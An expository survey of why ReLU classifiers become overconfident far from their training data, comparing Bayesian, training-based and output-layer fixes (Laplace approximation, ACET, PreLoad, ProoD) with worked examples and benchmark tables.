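
### A Gaussian distribution over the weights

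A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over a probability distribution of weights. It starts with a prior, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ₀² for every weight, and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior distribution that favours weights that fit the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights μ. Its covariance is

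Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹,

where H contains the second derivatives of the training loss and I is the identity matrix. If changing the weights in some direction raises the loss sharply, the data determine that combination of weights well and its variance is small. If the loss is flat, the variance stays close to σ₀². The method works on a network that has already finished training.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed what such a Gaussian does to the confidence of a two-class network far from the data. They first approximate the network's single logit as a linear function of its weights θ:

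f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; μ) + d(x)·(θ − μ),

where d(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. Since the weights are Gaussian, the logit is Gaussian too, with mean m = f(x; μ) and variance v = dᵀΣd. To average the sigmoid over this distribution, they use a standard formula, the probit approximation:

probability ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

The square root acts as a temperature that depends on the input and grows with the variance. An ordinary temperature fails because it stays fixed while the logit grows.

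### Why confidence stops short of 1

Once αx has entered its final linear region, the mean logit is a straight line, αs + a. The gradient d is the derivative of this expression with respect to the weights, so each of its entries is also a straight line in α. The standard deviation √v therefore grows in proportion to α, just as the mean does. Writing it as αq for large α, we get

m / √(1 + πv/8) → s / (q·√(π/8)).

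The distance cancels, so confidence tends to a constant below 1 as long as q is not zero. For example, with mean 0.5α and standard deviation 0.3α, the limit is sigmoid(2.66), or about 0.93. At α = 10, confidence is 0.913, compared with 0.993 for the trained network alone.

Far from the data, each network drawn from the Gaussian gives a probability near 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its slope. Slopes with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 are positive 95.2% of the time, so the exact average tends to 0.952. The earlier figure of 0.93 differs because it uses the probit approximation. The Gaussian thus behaves like an ensemble with infinitely many members, which can come very close to full agreement but never reach it.

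The argument also works if only the last layer's weights are random. The earlier layers then supply fixed features, which are straight lines in α, and the model reduces to Bayesian logistic regression on those features. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the logit's limit is at most

‖μ‖ / √(λπ/8),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the last layer's weight vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance. This bound can be very loose. If ‖μ‖ is 1, a λ of 1 keeps confidence below 0.83, but a λ of 0.01 only keeps it below 0.9999999.

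With two classes, the approximation never changes the predicted class or the accuracy, because it divides the logit by a positive number, which doesn't change the logit's sign.

### The price of a wide prior

The prior variance σ₀² controls how uncertain the network becomes. In principle it follows from the weight decay used in training, but practitioners often tune it afterwards. Suppose the logit is wα, the trained value of w is 0.5, and the loss has a curvature of 10 in w. The variance of w is then 1/(10 + 1/σ₀²).

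| Prior variance | Standard deviation of w | Confidence at α = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.987 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.912 | 0.934 |
| Infinite | 0.316 | 0.905 | 0.926 |

A wider prior lowers confidence at every distance, including near the data if the training inputs lie around α = 10. It also stops helping at some point, because the data fix w to within about 0.32 whatever the prior. Only in directions where the loss is flat can a wider prior keep raising the uncertainty. (Kristiadi and colleagues state a similar limit for whole networks, but their formula multiplies by the largest curvature where it should divide by it. Higher curvature means less uncertainty.)

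Choosing σ₀² to fit fresh labelled examples doesn't solve the problem, because those examples lie close to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose σ₀² to minimise the cross-entropy on such examples minus 0.25 times the average entropy on images of uniform noise. This rewards confidence on familiar images and doubt on noise.

### Tests on distant noise and ordinary images

The two-class tests used the pair of classes that a network confused most often in each of four image collections, and measured confidence on 2,000 uniform noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. The trained networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8%, and temperature scaling left it at 95.9% or more. A Laplace approximation on the last layer reduced the average to between 50.6% and 67.5%.

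But confidence also fell on ordinary test images. For the pair of handwritten digits, it dropped from 99.9% to 79.4%. A small convolutional network rarely confuses two digits, so the tuning had made the classifier underconfident on familiar inputs.

The tests with all classes multiplied the noise by 2,000. The table gives average confidence in percent. The last column is for a Laplace approximation that covers all layers and simplifies the covariance matrix.

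| Training data | Trained network, noise | Last-layer Laplace, test images | Last-layer Laplace, noise | All-layer Laplace, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 93.2 | 27.5 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 74.6 | 5.9 | 37.1 |

Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well on distant noise. On MNIST, however, the last-layer method was more confident about noise than about real digits. In an appendix, they suggest that the covariance may have been too small. That would fit the theorem, which rules out a confidence of exactly 1 but allows 99.9%.

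The good results also depend on favourable test inputs. Both the tuning and the tests used uniform noise. Scaling an image doesn't change its direction, so the test images lay in much the same narrow range of directions as the tuning images. We can't tell from this experiment how low confidence would be in other directions.

On ordinary unfamiliar images, confidence fell but detection improved only a little. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on images of house numbers dropped from 62.5% to 45.9%, while the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964. The AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance. It depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so lowering confidence improves it only if the ranking changes.

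The last-layer method is fast. It took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the trained network and about 150 seconds for the all-layer method in the table.

Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, combined the two kinds of averaging by fitting a last-layer Laplace approximation to each of five ensemble members. The ensemble captures differences between training runs, while each approximation captures the uncertainty around one run's solution. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with confidence in percent.

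| Method | Confidence, test images | Confidence, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 97.2 | 77.5 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Ensemble | 96.1 | 62.8 | 0.954 | 0.913 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.1 | 60.5 | 0.936 | 0.908 |
| Mixture | 93.8 | 52.3 | 0.962 | 0.920 |

The ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the single Gaussian did, even though its average confidence on house numbers was slightly higher. The mixture did best and took only about 6% longer than the ensemble to make predictions.

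Eschenhagen and colleagues also extended the theory to networks with any number of classes and no biases. For each class, let b be the length of its last-layer weight vector divided by √(λπ/8), as in the two-class bound. With ten classes, confidence far from the training data is at most 0.45 if every b is 1, and at most 0.9996 if every b is 5. For a mixture, the bound is the weighted average of its components' bounds.

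*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports better-calibrated uncertainty than its baselines with modest extra computation, but describes its out-of-distribution detection only as competitive.

### Infinitely many places to bend

Under the Laplace approximation, confidence levels off at a constant because the mean and standard deviation of the network's output grow at the same rate. For confidence to fall to its minimum, the standard deviation has to grow faster than the mean. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig achieve this by adding infinitely many ReLU units with random output weights.

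Take one input x and a unit ReLU(x − c). If its output weight is random with mean zero, the variance it adds at any x above c is proportional to (x − c)². With finitely many units, all of them are eventually on, and the total variance grows like x². Now spread infinitely many units evenly over all c > 0, and scale down the variance of each weight so that the total stays finite. The variance at x becomes

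σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

The extra power of x comes from the units that switch on as the input moves farther from the data. A finite network has a last bend, after which its slope never changes. The added units allow further bends at every distance, and the training data contain no information about these bends.

The full construction mirrors these units for negative inputs and averages the variance over all input features. It adds an independent random function of this kind to each logit. These functions have mean zero and almost no variance near the origin. If the data have been centred and scaled to lie near the origin, predictions for inputs similar to the training data hardly change, so the method needs no retraining.

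The table continues the example with mean 0.5α and standard deviation 0.3α. The last column adds 0.01α³ to the variance.

| α | Trained network | Gaussian weights | With the cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.913 | 0.848 |
| 100 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.934 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1 to over 2,000 decimal places | 0.935 | 0.52 |

With the cubic term, confidence peaks at about 0.85 near α = 8 and then falls. The temperature now grows like α^1.5 and the mean like α, so the scaled logit shrinks like 1/√α, and confidence doesn't fall to 0.51 until α is about 40,000. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that for C classes every probability tends to 1/C in every direction. Each sampled network is still nearly certain, but the added random functions eventually outweigh the trained slopes, so the networks split evenly among the classes.

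This guarantee comes from the method's design, not from anything the network has learned. Far from the training data, the method in effect adds noise according to the size of the input features and how that size is spread across them. With 784 features, the variance grows 28 times as fast along a single feature's axis as along the diagonal, at the same distance from the origin.

In the experiments, the extension lowered confidence on scaled test images to the uniform level for all four image datasets, at fairly small scaling factors. With the last-layer Laplace approximation alone, confidence stayed above that level, most clearly on MNIST.

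The cubic term is too small to matter near the data. For ordinary unfamiliar images, Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added the same random functions to the hidden layers, where these images may lie farther from the training data than in pixel space. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over five collections.

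| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| Extension, tuned on familiar images | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| Extension, tuned with noise as well | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The gain is large on MNIST and modest elsewhere. Even with the best method, the CIFAR-100 classifier still accepts 63% of unfamiliar images as familiar. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did worse than a single network. Eschenhagen and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a different measure and different test collections.

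Tuning with noise images made the confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate. Tuning with real photographs from another collection improved detection further but made that confidence even less accurate. One variance setting per layer cannot produce both high uncertainty on unfamiliar images and low uncertainty on nearby training images.

### Every measure of uncertainty levels off

Confidence is only one way to summarise a set of predictions. Ulmer and Cinà examined three others that use several networks:

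- Class variance measures how much the probability of each class varies between networks, averaged over the classes.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction.
- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which leaves the part that comes from disagreement.

They proved that confidence and all three measures tend to fixed values as a single input feature is scaled without limit. The theorem covers both ensembles and methods that sample networks from an approximate posterior.

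The vote shares determine the limits when each network becomes certain of one class. Each network's entropy tends to zero, so mutual information and predictive entropy tend to the same value. For five networks and two classes, the possible limits are as follows.

| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
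| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Once the networks' votes no longer change with distance, no measure in the table distinguishes an input at ten times the training range from one at a thousand times. When the networks are unanimous, every measure indicates complete certainty.

The theorem requires the matrix V of each network's final region to have no zero entries. Ulmer and Cinà use this condition to show that the gradient of each measure tends to zero, so small changes to any feature eventually have almost no effect on the measure. The gradient result also requires the entries in the scaled feature's column to differ, as in the single-network case. The measures approach fixed levels without either condition, because the softmax of linear functions always has a limit.

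Ulmer and Cinà describe an exception at decision boundaries. If a boundary runs parallel to the axis of the scaled feature, the prediction can stay uncertain however far the input moves along it, but an input eventually moves away from a tilted boundary. They plotted uncertainty measures for two crescent-shaped clusters of points and found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty, with bands of change along the boundaries. These areas were less uniform for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ.

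### Is a constant level a fix or a failure?

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the methods extend the certainty of familiar regions to unfamiliar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues regard it as a fix if confidence far from the training data approaches a limit below 1. The two mathematical results are compatible, since a limit below 1 is still a fixed level, but the two groups disagree about what a detector should do.

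Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector to become increasingly uncertain as an input moves away from the training data. No measure based on class probabilities can do this forever, and even with the infinite-feature extension, confidence levels off at 1/C. A detector that only has to accept or reject inputs can work without measuring distance, but its uncertainty far from the data must lie on the other side of the threshold from its uncertainty on familiar inputs.

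Even if confidence far from the training data has a limit below 1, a threshold may not separate distant noise from test images. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, a threshold easily separates them on CIFAR-10. The approximation doesn't fix the problem on MNIST, where any threshold that accepts most digits also accepts most of the noise. The same theorem covers the two-class version of both cases.

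The proof in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* also shows that scaling up an input never lowers confidence in a two-class network without biases. No confidence threshold can therefore accept a training image and reject a scaled-up copy of it. In the paper's experiments, however, confidence fell towards one half as test images were scaled up. The proof implies that this fall depended on the biases, which change how the mean and variance compare near the data.

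The practical difference between the two papers is therefore smaller than their titles suggest. Ulmer and Cinà are right that nothing in an ordinary ensemble forces the final level to be low. With a Laplace approximation, the designer has some control over that level through the covariance, and Ulmer and Cinà list the Bayesian approach of Kristiadi and colleagues as a promising direction.

### Periodic activations and a prior that never changes

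In a Bayesian ReLU network, the mean and standard deviation of the output both grow with distance from the training data. Periodic activations remove this growth. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) shows that these activations can make a network's prior look the same everywhere in the input space.

With random weights, a very wide hidden layer produces a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel κ(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at two inputs. Consider units √2·sin(wx + b) with b spread evenly over a full period. Averaging the product of a unit's outputs at x and x′ over b gives cos(w(x − x′)), so

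κ(x, x′) = the average of cos(w(x − x′)) over w.

The kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs, a property called stationarity. If w has a standard normal distribution, the kernel equals e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the inputs. Given a single exact training label of 1, the posterior at distance r has mean e^(−r²/2) and variance 1 − e^(−r²). The mean falls from 0.61 at r = 1 to 0.01 at r = 3, while the variance rises from 0.63 to 0.9999. Beyond that distance, the label has almost no influence and the model returns to its prior.

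For a classifier with a symmetric prior, this means all classes become equally likely. A single sine network's predictions alternate between uncertain and confident, but far from the data, networks with different frequencies go out of phase and their average prediction becomes uncertain. The distribution chosen for w determines how quickly this happens. Meronen and colleagues show that Student-t weights give the Matérn kernels, a standard family in spatial statistics, and that triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU work approximately as well as sines.

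The result is exact only with infinitely many units. With N units whose frequencies stay fixed, the average of the cosines keeps fluctuating around zero by about 1/√(2N), which is 0.13 for 30 units and 0.016 for 2,000. Meronen and colleagues needed fairly large layers in their image tests, but they attribute this to poor estimates of the uncertainty in the biases. With a more accurate sampling method, 30 units were enough on a toy problem.

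The image tests used the periodic activation in a single layer after a conventional feature extractor, so the prior is stationary in the space of features, not pixels. Rotating handwritten digits reduced accuracy to below 20%, but the periodic networks' average confidence never fell much below 55%. The ReLU network was even more overconfident. Leaving out the Laplace approximation hardly changed these results, so the benefit came from the activation and its training, not from averaging over weights.

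For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best periodic model raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.961 to 0.988, using the variance of the predictions as the score. On CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training data, it lowered the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942. A model with a local activation, whose prior is stationary only near the origin, reached an AUROC of 0.987 on house numbers and 0.976 on CIFAR-100. These tests therefore give little evidence that stationarity over the whole space helps with ordinary images.

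The two kinds of model differ far from the origin, where the prior variance of the local model shrinks to zero. Its predictions there have almost no spread, so a detector based on variance would classify a distant input as familiar. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a similar problem for networks trained to imitate a chosen Gaussian process. Training enforces the match only over a limited range of inputs, and outside that range the network can be too confident or too uncertain. The paper proposes periodic activations with trainable parameters to extend the match.

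## Training methods and output layers that lower far-away confidence

Instead of averaging, which leaves each ReLU network unchanged, developers can train a single network to give low confidence on inputs that belong to no class, or change how its scores become probabilities. The extra training lowers confidence on inputs like those used in training, but the theorem about scaled inputs still applies, so confidence still tends to 1 far along almost every ray. Guaranteeing that confidence tends to a value below 1 requires a different output layer.

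### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods in the same paper as their theorem. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and minimises

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of maxₖ log pₖ(z),

where x is a training image with label y, z is a noise image and pₖ is the probability of class k. The first average is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the logarithm of the confidence on noise. With ten classes, it falls from 0 at full certainty to −2.30 at complete doubt. Hein and colleagues set λ = 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurred each image and stretched its contrast.

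A network can give low confidence on these noise images and still be certain about slightly different ones. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces each z by the worst image near it:

max over u of maxₖ log pₖ(u), where no pixel of u differs from z by more than 0.3.

Training used 40 steps of gradient ascent to search for u. The tests used 200, which made the search harder to withstand. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

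| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst image near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

CEDA and ACET both reduced confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes, but only ACET also kept confidence low on inputs close to the noise. Neither method raised the test error, which was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. On the other three data sets, ACET's test error stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that of ordinary training.

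Among real photographs, confidence fell by two thirds on house numbers but hardly moved on CIFAR-100 images and classrooms. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to lower when the unfamiliar images are structured like the training images. The search for worst-case images is not always necessary. On handwritten digits, CEDA, which omits the search, lowered confidence near noise to 0.102, compared with 0.162 for ACET.

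### Scaling still produces certainty

Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment on the ACET networks, with the same target of 99.9% confidence. They also capped the pixel values of the scaled images at 1 and counted how many of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

| Training data | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% after clipping, ordinary | Over 95% after clipping, ACET |
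|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET raised the factor more than fivefold for CIFAR-10 and less than twofold for SVHN. It made no difference for CIFAR-100, although Hein and colleagues describe the factors as significantly higher for ACET in general. The digit network was the extreme case. Its top logit's lead over the others grew by at most about 9 as the image was scaled up by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵, so training had made the logits almost flat along these rays.

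For ordinary networks, the clipped images are more worrying than the scaled ones because all their pixel values are valid. At a scaling factor of 8.1, the median for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, clipping sets about 88% of a uniform noise image's values to 1. The network is then nearly certain about the class of a speckled, almost white image. ACET mostly fixes this, except on SVHN.

All these noise images point in similar directions from the origin. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested other directions by moving CIFAR-100 images along random directions that brighten some pixels and darken others. Every CIFAR-10 network they tested, except two certified detectors, approached full confidence, including those that started with low confidence.

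The same pattern appears outside image classification research. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), all the fully connected ReLU classifiers assigned extreme probabilities to out-of-distribution data, even with more training data. Two nonparametric models, a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, assigned probabilities around 0.5.

### Weighing the classifier against two densities

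Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, keep the ReLU classifier but combine it with two estimates of how common an input is. One density describes the training data and the other describes outliers, a large collection of unrelated images. Let r be the first density divided by the second at x, and let c be the classifier's own confidence. If familiar inputs and outliers are equally likely beforehand, the combined confidence with K classes is

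(r·c + 1/K) / (r + 1).

The combined confidence is close to c when r is large and close to 1/K when r is small, even if c is 1. Since c cannot exceed 1, the combined confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·r, so the guarantee only requires r to approach 0 far from the training data.

Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped bumps (100 in the experiments). If every bump in the outlier density is wider than every bump in the data density, the data density falls faster in all directions, and r shrinks roughly like exp(−distance²). The classifier's logits still grow linearly, but they affect the output only through c, which is multiplied by a factor that goes to zero.

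Suppose there is one input, x, with two classes and a logit gap of 2x. The data density and the outlier density each have a single bump centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively.

| x | Classifier alone | r | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 1.37 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.446 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.068 | 0.532 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.005 | 0.502 |

The combination lowers confidence even at x = 1, in the middle of the data, because two bumps in one dimension are hard to tell apart. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour photograph, the same two bumps make the ratio r fall almost abruptly with distance. It is 1 at about 1.36 times the typical distance of the data from the centre, and 0.0002 only 0.2% farther out.

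Meinke and Hein's theorem also gives how far an input must be from the training data for every probability to be at most (1 + ε)/K, but the printed distance is too short. In this example, with a training point at zero and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of 2.66. The combined confidence there is 0.561, above the bound of 0.505. The formula's last term is missing a factor of √2, and including it raises the distance to 3.76. The error does not affect the limit of 1/K.

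Because the densities have a simple form, the method can also bound confidence over a whole ball of inputs. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and found the largest ball around each on which their method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/K. They then searched these balls for images that other methods classified with more confidence than a typical test image. On CIFAR-10, they found such images in every ball for ordinary training, a deep ensemble and outlier exposure, which resembles CEDA but uses real photographs in place of noise. They found none for ACET trained on the same photographs. But when they trained ACET around uniform noise, they found such images in 64.5% of the balls, because the balls have a different shape from the neighbourhoods it had trained on. The comparison favours Meinke and Hein's method because they used its guarantee to choose the balls.

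### What the densities cost

The guarantee requires a set of outliers and a limit on the widths of the bumps, and Meinke and Hein enforce this limit at every training step. It also lowers the classifier's confidence on some images that resemble the training data. Confidence was below 11% on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and below 1.1% on 1.3% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

The error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for ordinary training, although Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy. The combination alone cannot explain the increase, because it never changes which class ranks highest. The classifier is also trained differently, and outlier exposure also had a higher error than ordinary training, at 24.7%.

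On ordinary unfamiliar images, the densities add little. When a CIFAR-10 network had to reject CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC was 0.873 with ordinary training, 0.953 with outlier exposure and 0.942 with the densities. A mixture of 100 bumps in pixel space is too crude to separate one animal photograph from another, so the improvement over ordinary training comes from the outliers.

*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) estimates density on the features produced by a ReLU encoder instead of on the pixels. The density controls the evidence, the weight the model gives to what it has learned relative to its prior. The proof that evidence vanishes far away starts from the same lemma as the overconfidence theorem. Far along a ray, the features are t·Vx + a, and this linear growth is what makes a softmax certain. Here it sends the features to infinity, where the density of a Gaussian mixture tends to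 zero, so the evidence vanishes and the model becomes uncertain.

The theorem assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent, which ensures that Vx is nonzero for almost every x. In a region where all the relevant units output zero, the features stop changing and the evidence can stay high at any distance. Layer normalisation in the encoder could cause the same problem, because it stops the features from growing.

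*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts how single cells respond to interventions, adopts this theorem with its conditions. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) replaces the affine function in each linear region of the network with a Gaussian fitted to the data in and around that region. It also adds a small constant to every class's likelihood. Far from the data, the Gaussians shrink toward zero and only the constants remain, so the classes become equally likely if their constants are equal.

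### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Some methods have a different guarantee, called distance awareness. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) defines a method as distance aware if it has an uncertainty measure that is a monotonic function of an input's average squared distance from the training data, and proves that its own method has this property under certain conditions. Distance awareness does not guarantee high uncertainty far from the training data, because a monotonic function can level off at a low value.

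With Euclidean distance, the average squared distance from a point to the data equals the point's squared distance from the data's mean, plus a constant. If half the data lie near −10 and half near 10, this average is about 200 at either cluster and about 100 at the empty point halfway between them. Under this definition, a distance-aware measure that rises with distance would therefore be lowest where there are no data.

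*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) derives a bound on a network's prediction error that grows with the input's distance from the nearest training point. The bound is reported alongside the prediction and does not change the prediction itself. It holds only if the true function belongs to a chosen set of admissible functions.

### An extra class with a quadratic score

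Developers can also add a "none of these" class and train it on outliers, but the theorem still applies if this is the only change. The new class's logit is also linear far along a ray, so it is the highest there only if it happens to have the largest slope.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others. If G(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer, an ordinary class has the logit w·G(x) + b, while the extra class has

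w₊·G(x)² + b₊,

where the square applies to each value separately and every entry of w₊ is positive. Far along a ray, G grows in proportion to t, so the ordinary logits grow like t and the extra one like t². The method is called PreLoad.

Rashid and colleagues prove that in any network with this extra class, no original class has a probability that tends to 1 along a ray. They also prove that in ReLU networks, the extra class has the highest probability far along almost every ray. The second theorem assumes that V, the matrix that gives the features in the final region, has no identical rows. This assumption usually fails if the features come from a ReLU layer, because any two units that are off in that region both have rows of zeros. But the proof requires only one feature that keeps growing.

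Neither theorem gives the distance at which the extra class overtakes the ordinary ones. Suppose the only feature is x, two ordinary classes have logits x and 0, and the extra class has logit 0.01x² − 5. At x = 50, the first ordinary class leads the extra class by 30 and has a probability within 10⁻¹³ of 1. The extra class overtakes it only at x ≈ 105. If the weight on x² were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, this would happen at x ≈ 10,005. Training on outliers determines this weight, and nothing in the construction keeps it from being small.

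In the main test, Rashid and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had the same result on the scaled noise. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, four of real images and two of noise.

| Method | Scaled noise | Other images, CIFAR-10 | Other images, CIFAR-100 |
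|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |

The linear extra class averages 20.0 with a standard error of 20.0 over five runs, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. This fits the theory, because uniform noise images all point in similar directions, so within one run the extra class has the steepest slope for nearly all of them or nearly none.

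The two versions of the extra class perform about equally well on the other images, so the success closer in comes from training on outliers, and the square's contribution is to remove the failure far away. PreLoad therefore depends on its 300,000 outlier images as much as earlier methods do. The classifier can also now label a familiar but unusual image "none".

*ContraMap* (2026), a method for mapping a robot's surroundings, also trains an extra class on noise. The paper shows that the probability of this class should rise with distance from the data if the noise is uniform and the density of the data falls with distance. This result describes the ideal classifier for such training data and does not prove how a trained network behaves as the distance goes to infinity.

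### A detector with only negative output weights

The later method of Meinke and colleagues, called ProoD, replaces the two densities with a second ReLU network that separates familiar inputs from outliers. If q is the probability this detector gives to "familiar", the probability of class k becomes

q·pₖ + (1 − q)/K,

where pₖ comes from the ordinary classifier. Confidence is therefore at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·q.

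An ordinary ReLU detector would also become certain far from the training data, and might classify inputs there as familiar. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by forcing all the weights in the detector's last layer to be negative. Its score is then a constant b minus a positively weighted sum of the last hidden units, which are never negative, so each unit can only lower the score. If at least one unit keeps growing along a ray, the score falls linearly without limit, q tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K. With a score of 3 − 0.5t, for example, q is below 0.001 at t = 20, and the confidence over ten classes is at most 0.101.

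The guarantee relies on the growth that normally causes overconfidence, and controls only its sign. The condition fails if every unit in the last hidden layer stops growing. Meinke and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for directions that kept the detector's score high, but q still fell to zero in all 100 directions they found.

The sign constraint also keeps the score from exceeding b, which limits q even for ordinary images. When b is 3, its value at the start of training, q cannot exceed 0.953. Meinke and colleagues raised b after training the detector and before training the classifier, which increases q for familiar images but weakens the guarantees. For CIFAR-10, they raised b by 3, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by about 20.

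ProoD's second guarantee covers small changes to an outlier. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already used interval bound propagation for this purpose, which gives every pixel a range and then computes the range of each unit in turn. If a unit computes ReLU(2p − 3q), with p between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0 and 0.9. The ranges widen from layer to layer, which restricted the earlier method to shallow classifiers. In ProoD only the detector has to be shallow, so the classifier can be any network. On CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.99% for ProoD, 95.01% for ordinary training and about 87% for their retrained versions of the earlier method.

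The next table compares ProoD with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound that holds even if an attacker changes every pixel of the unfamiliar image by up to 0.01.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| House numbers | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| Classrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.583 |
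| Smooth noise | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.382 |

Values near 0.5 would be useless without an attacker, but attacks of this size reduced outlier exposure's values to below 0.03. On CIFAR-100 the guarantees are much weaker, between 0.09 and 0.23. ProoD also needs a suitable set of outliers, and training its detector takes about 16 hours on one GPU, compared with just over four hours for the classifier.

The earlier networks from Bitterwolf and colleagues were the other certified detectors whose confidence stayed low along random directions, although no theorem guarantees that it will. Meinke and colleagues found that, in every distant region they examined, all the units feeding the output layer were at zero, so the logits were constant. The overconfidence theorem does not cover constant logits, and an unusual training method appears to have produced them here.

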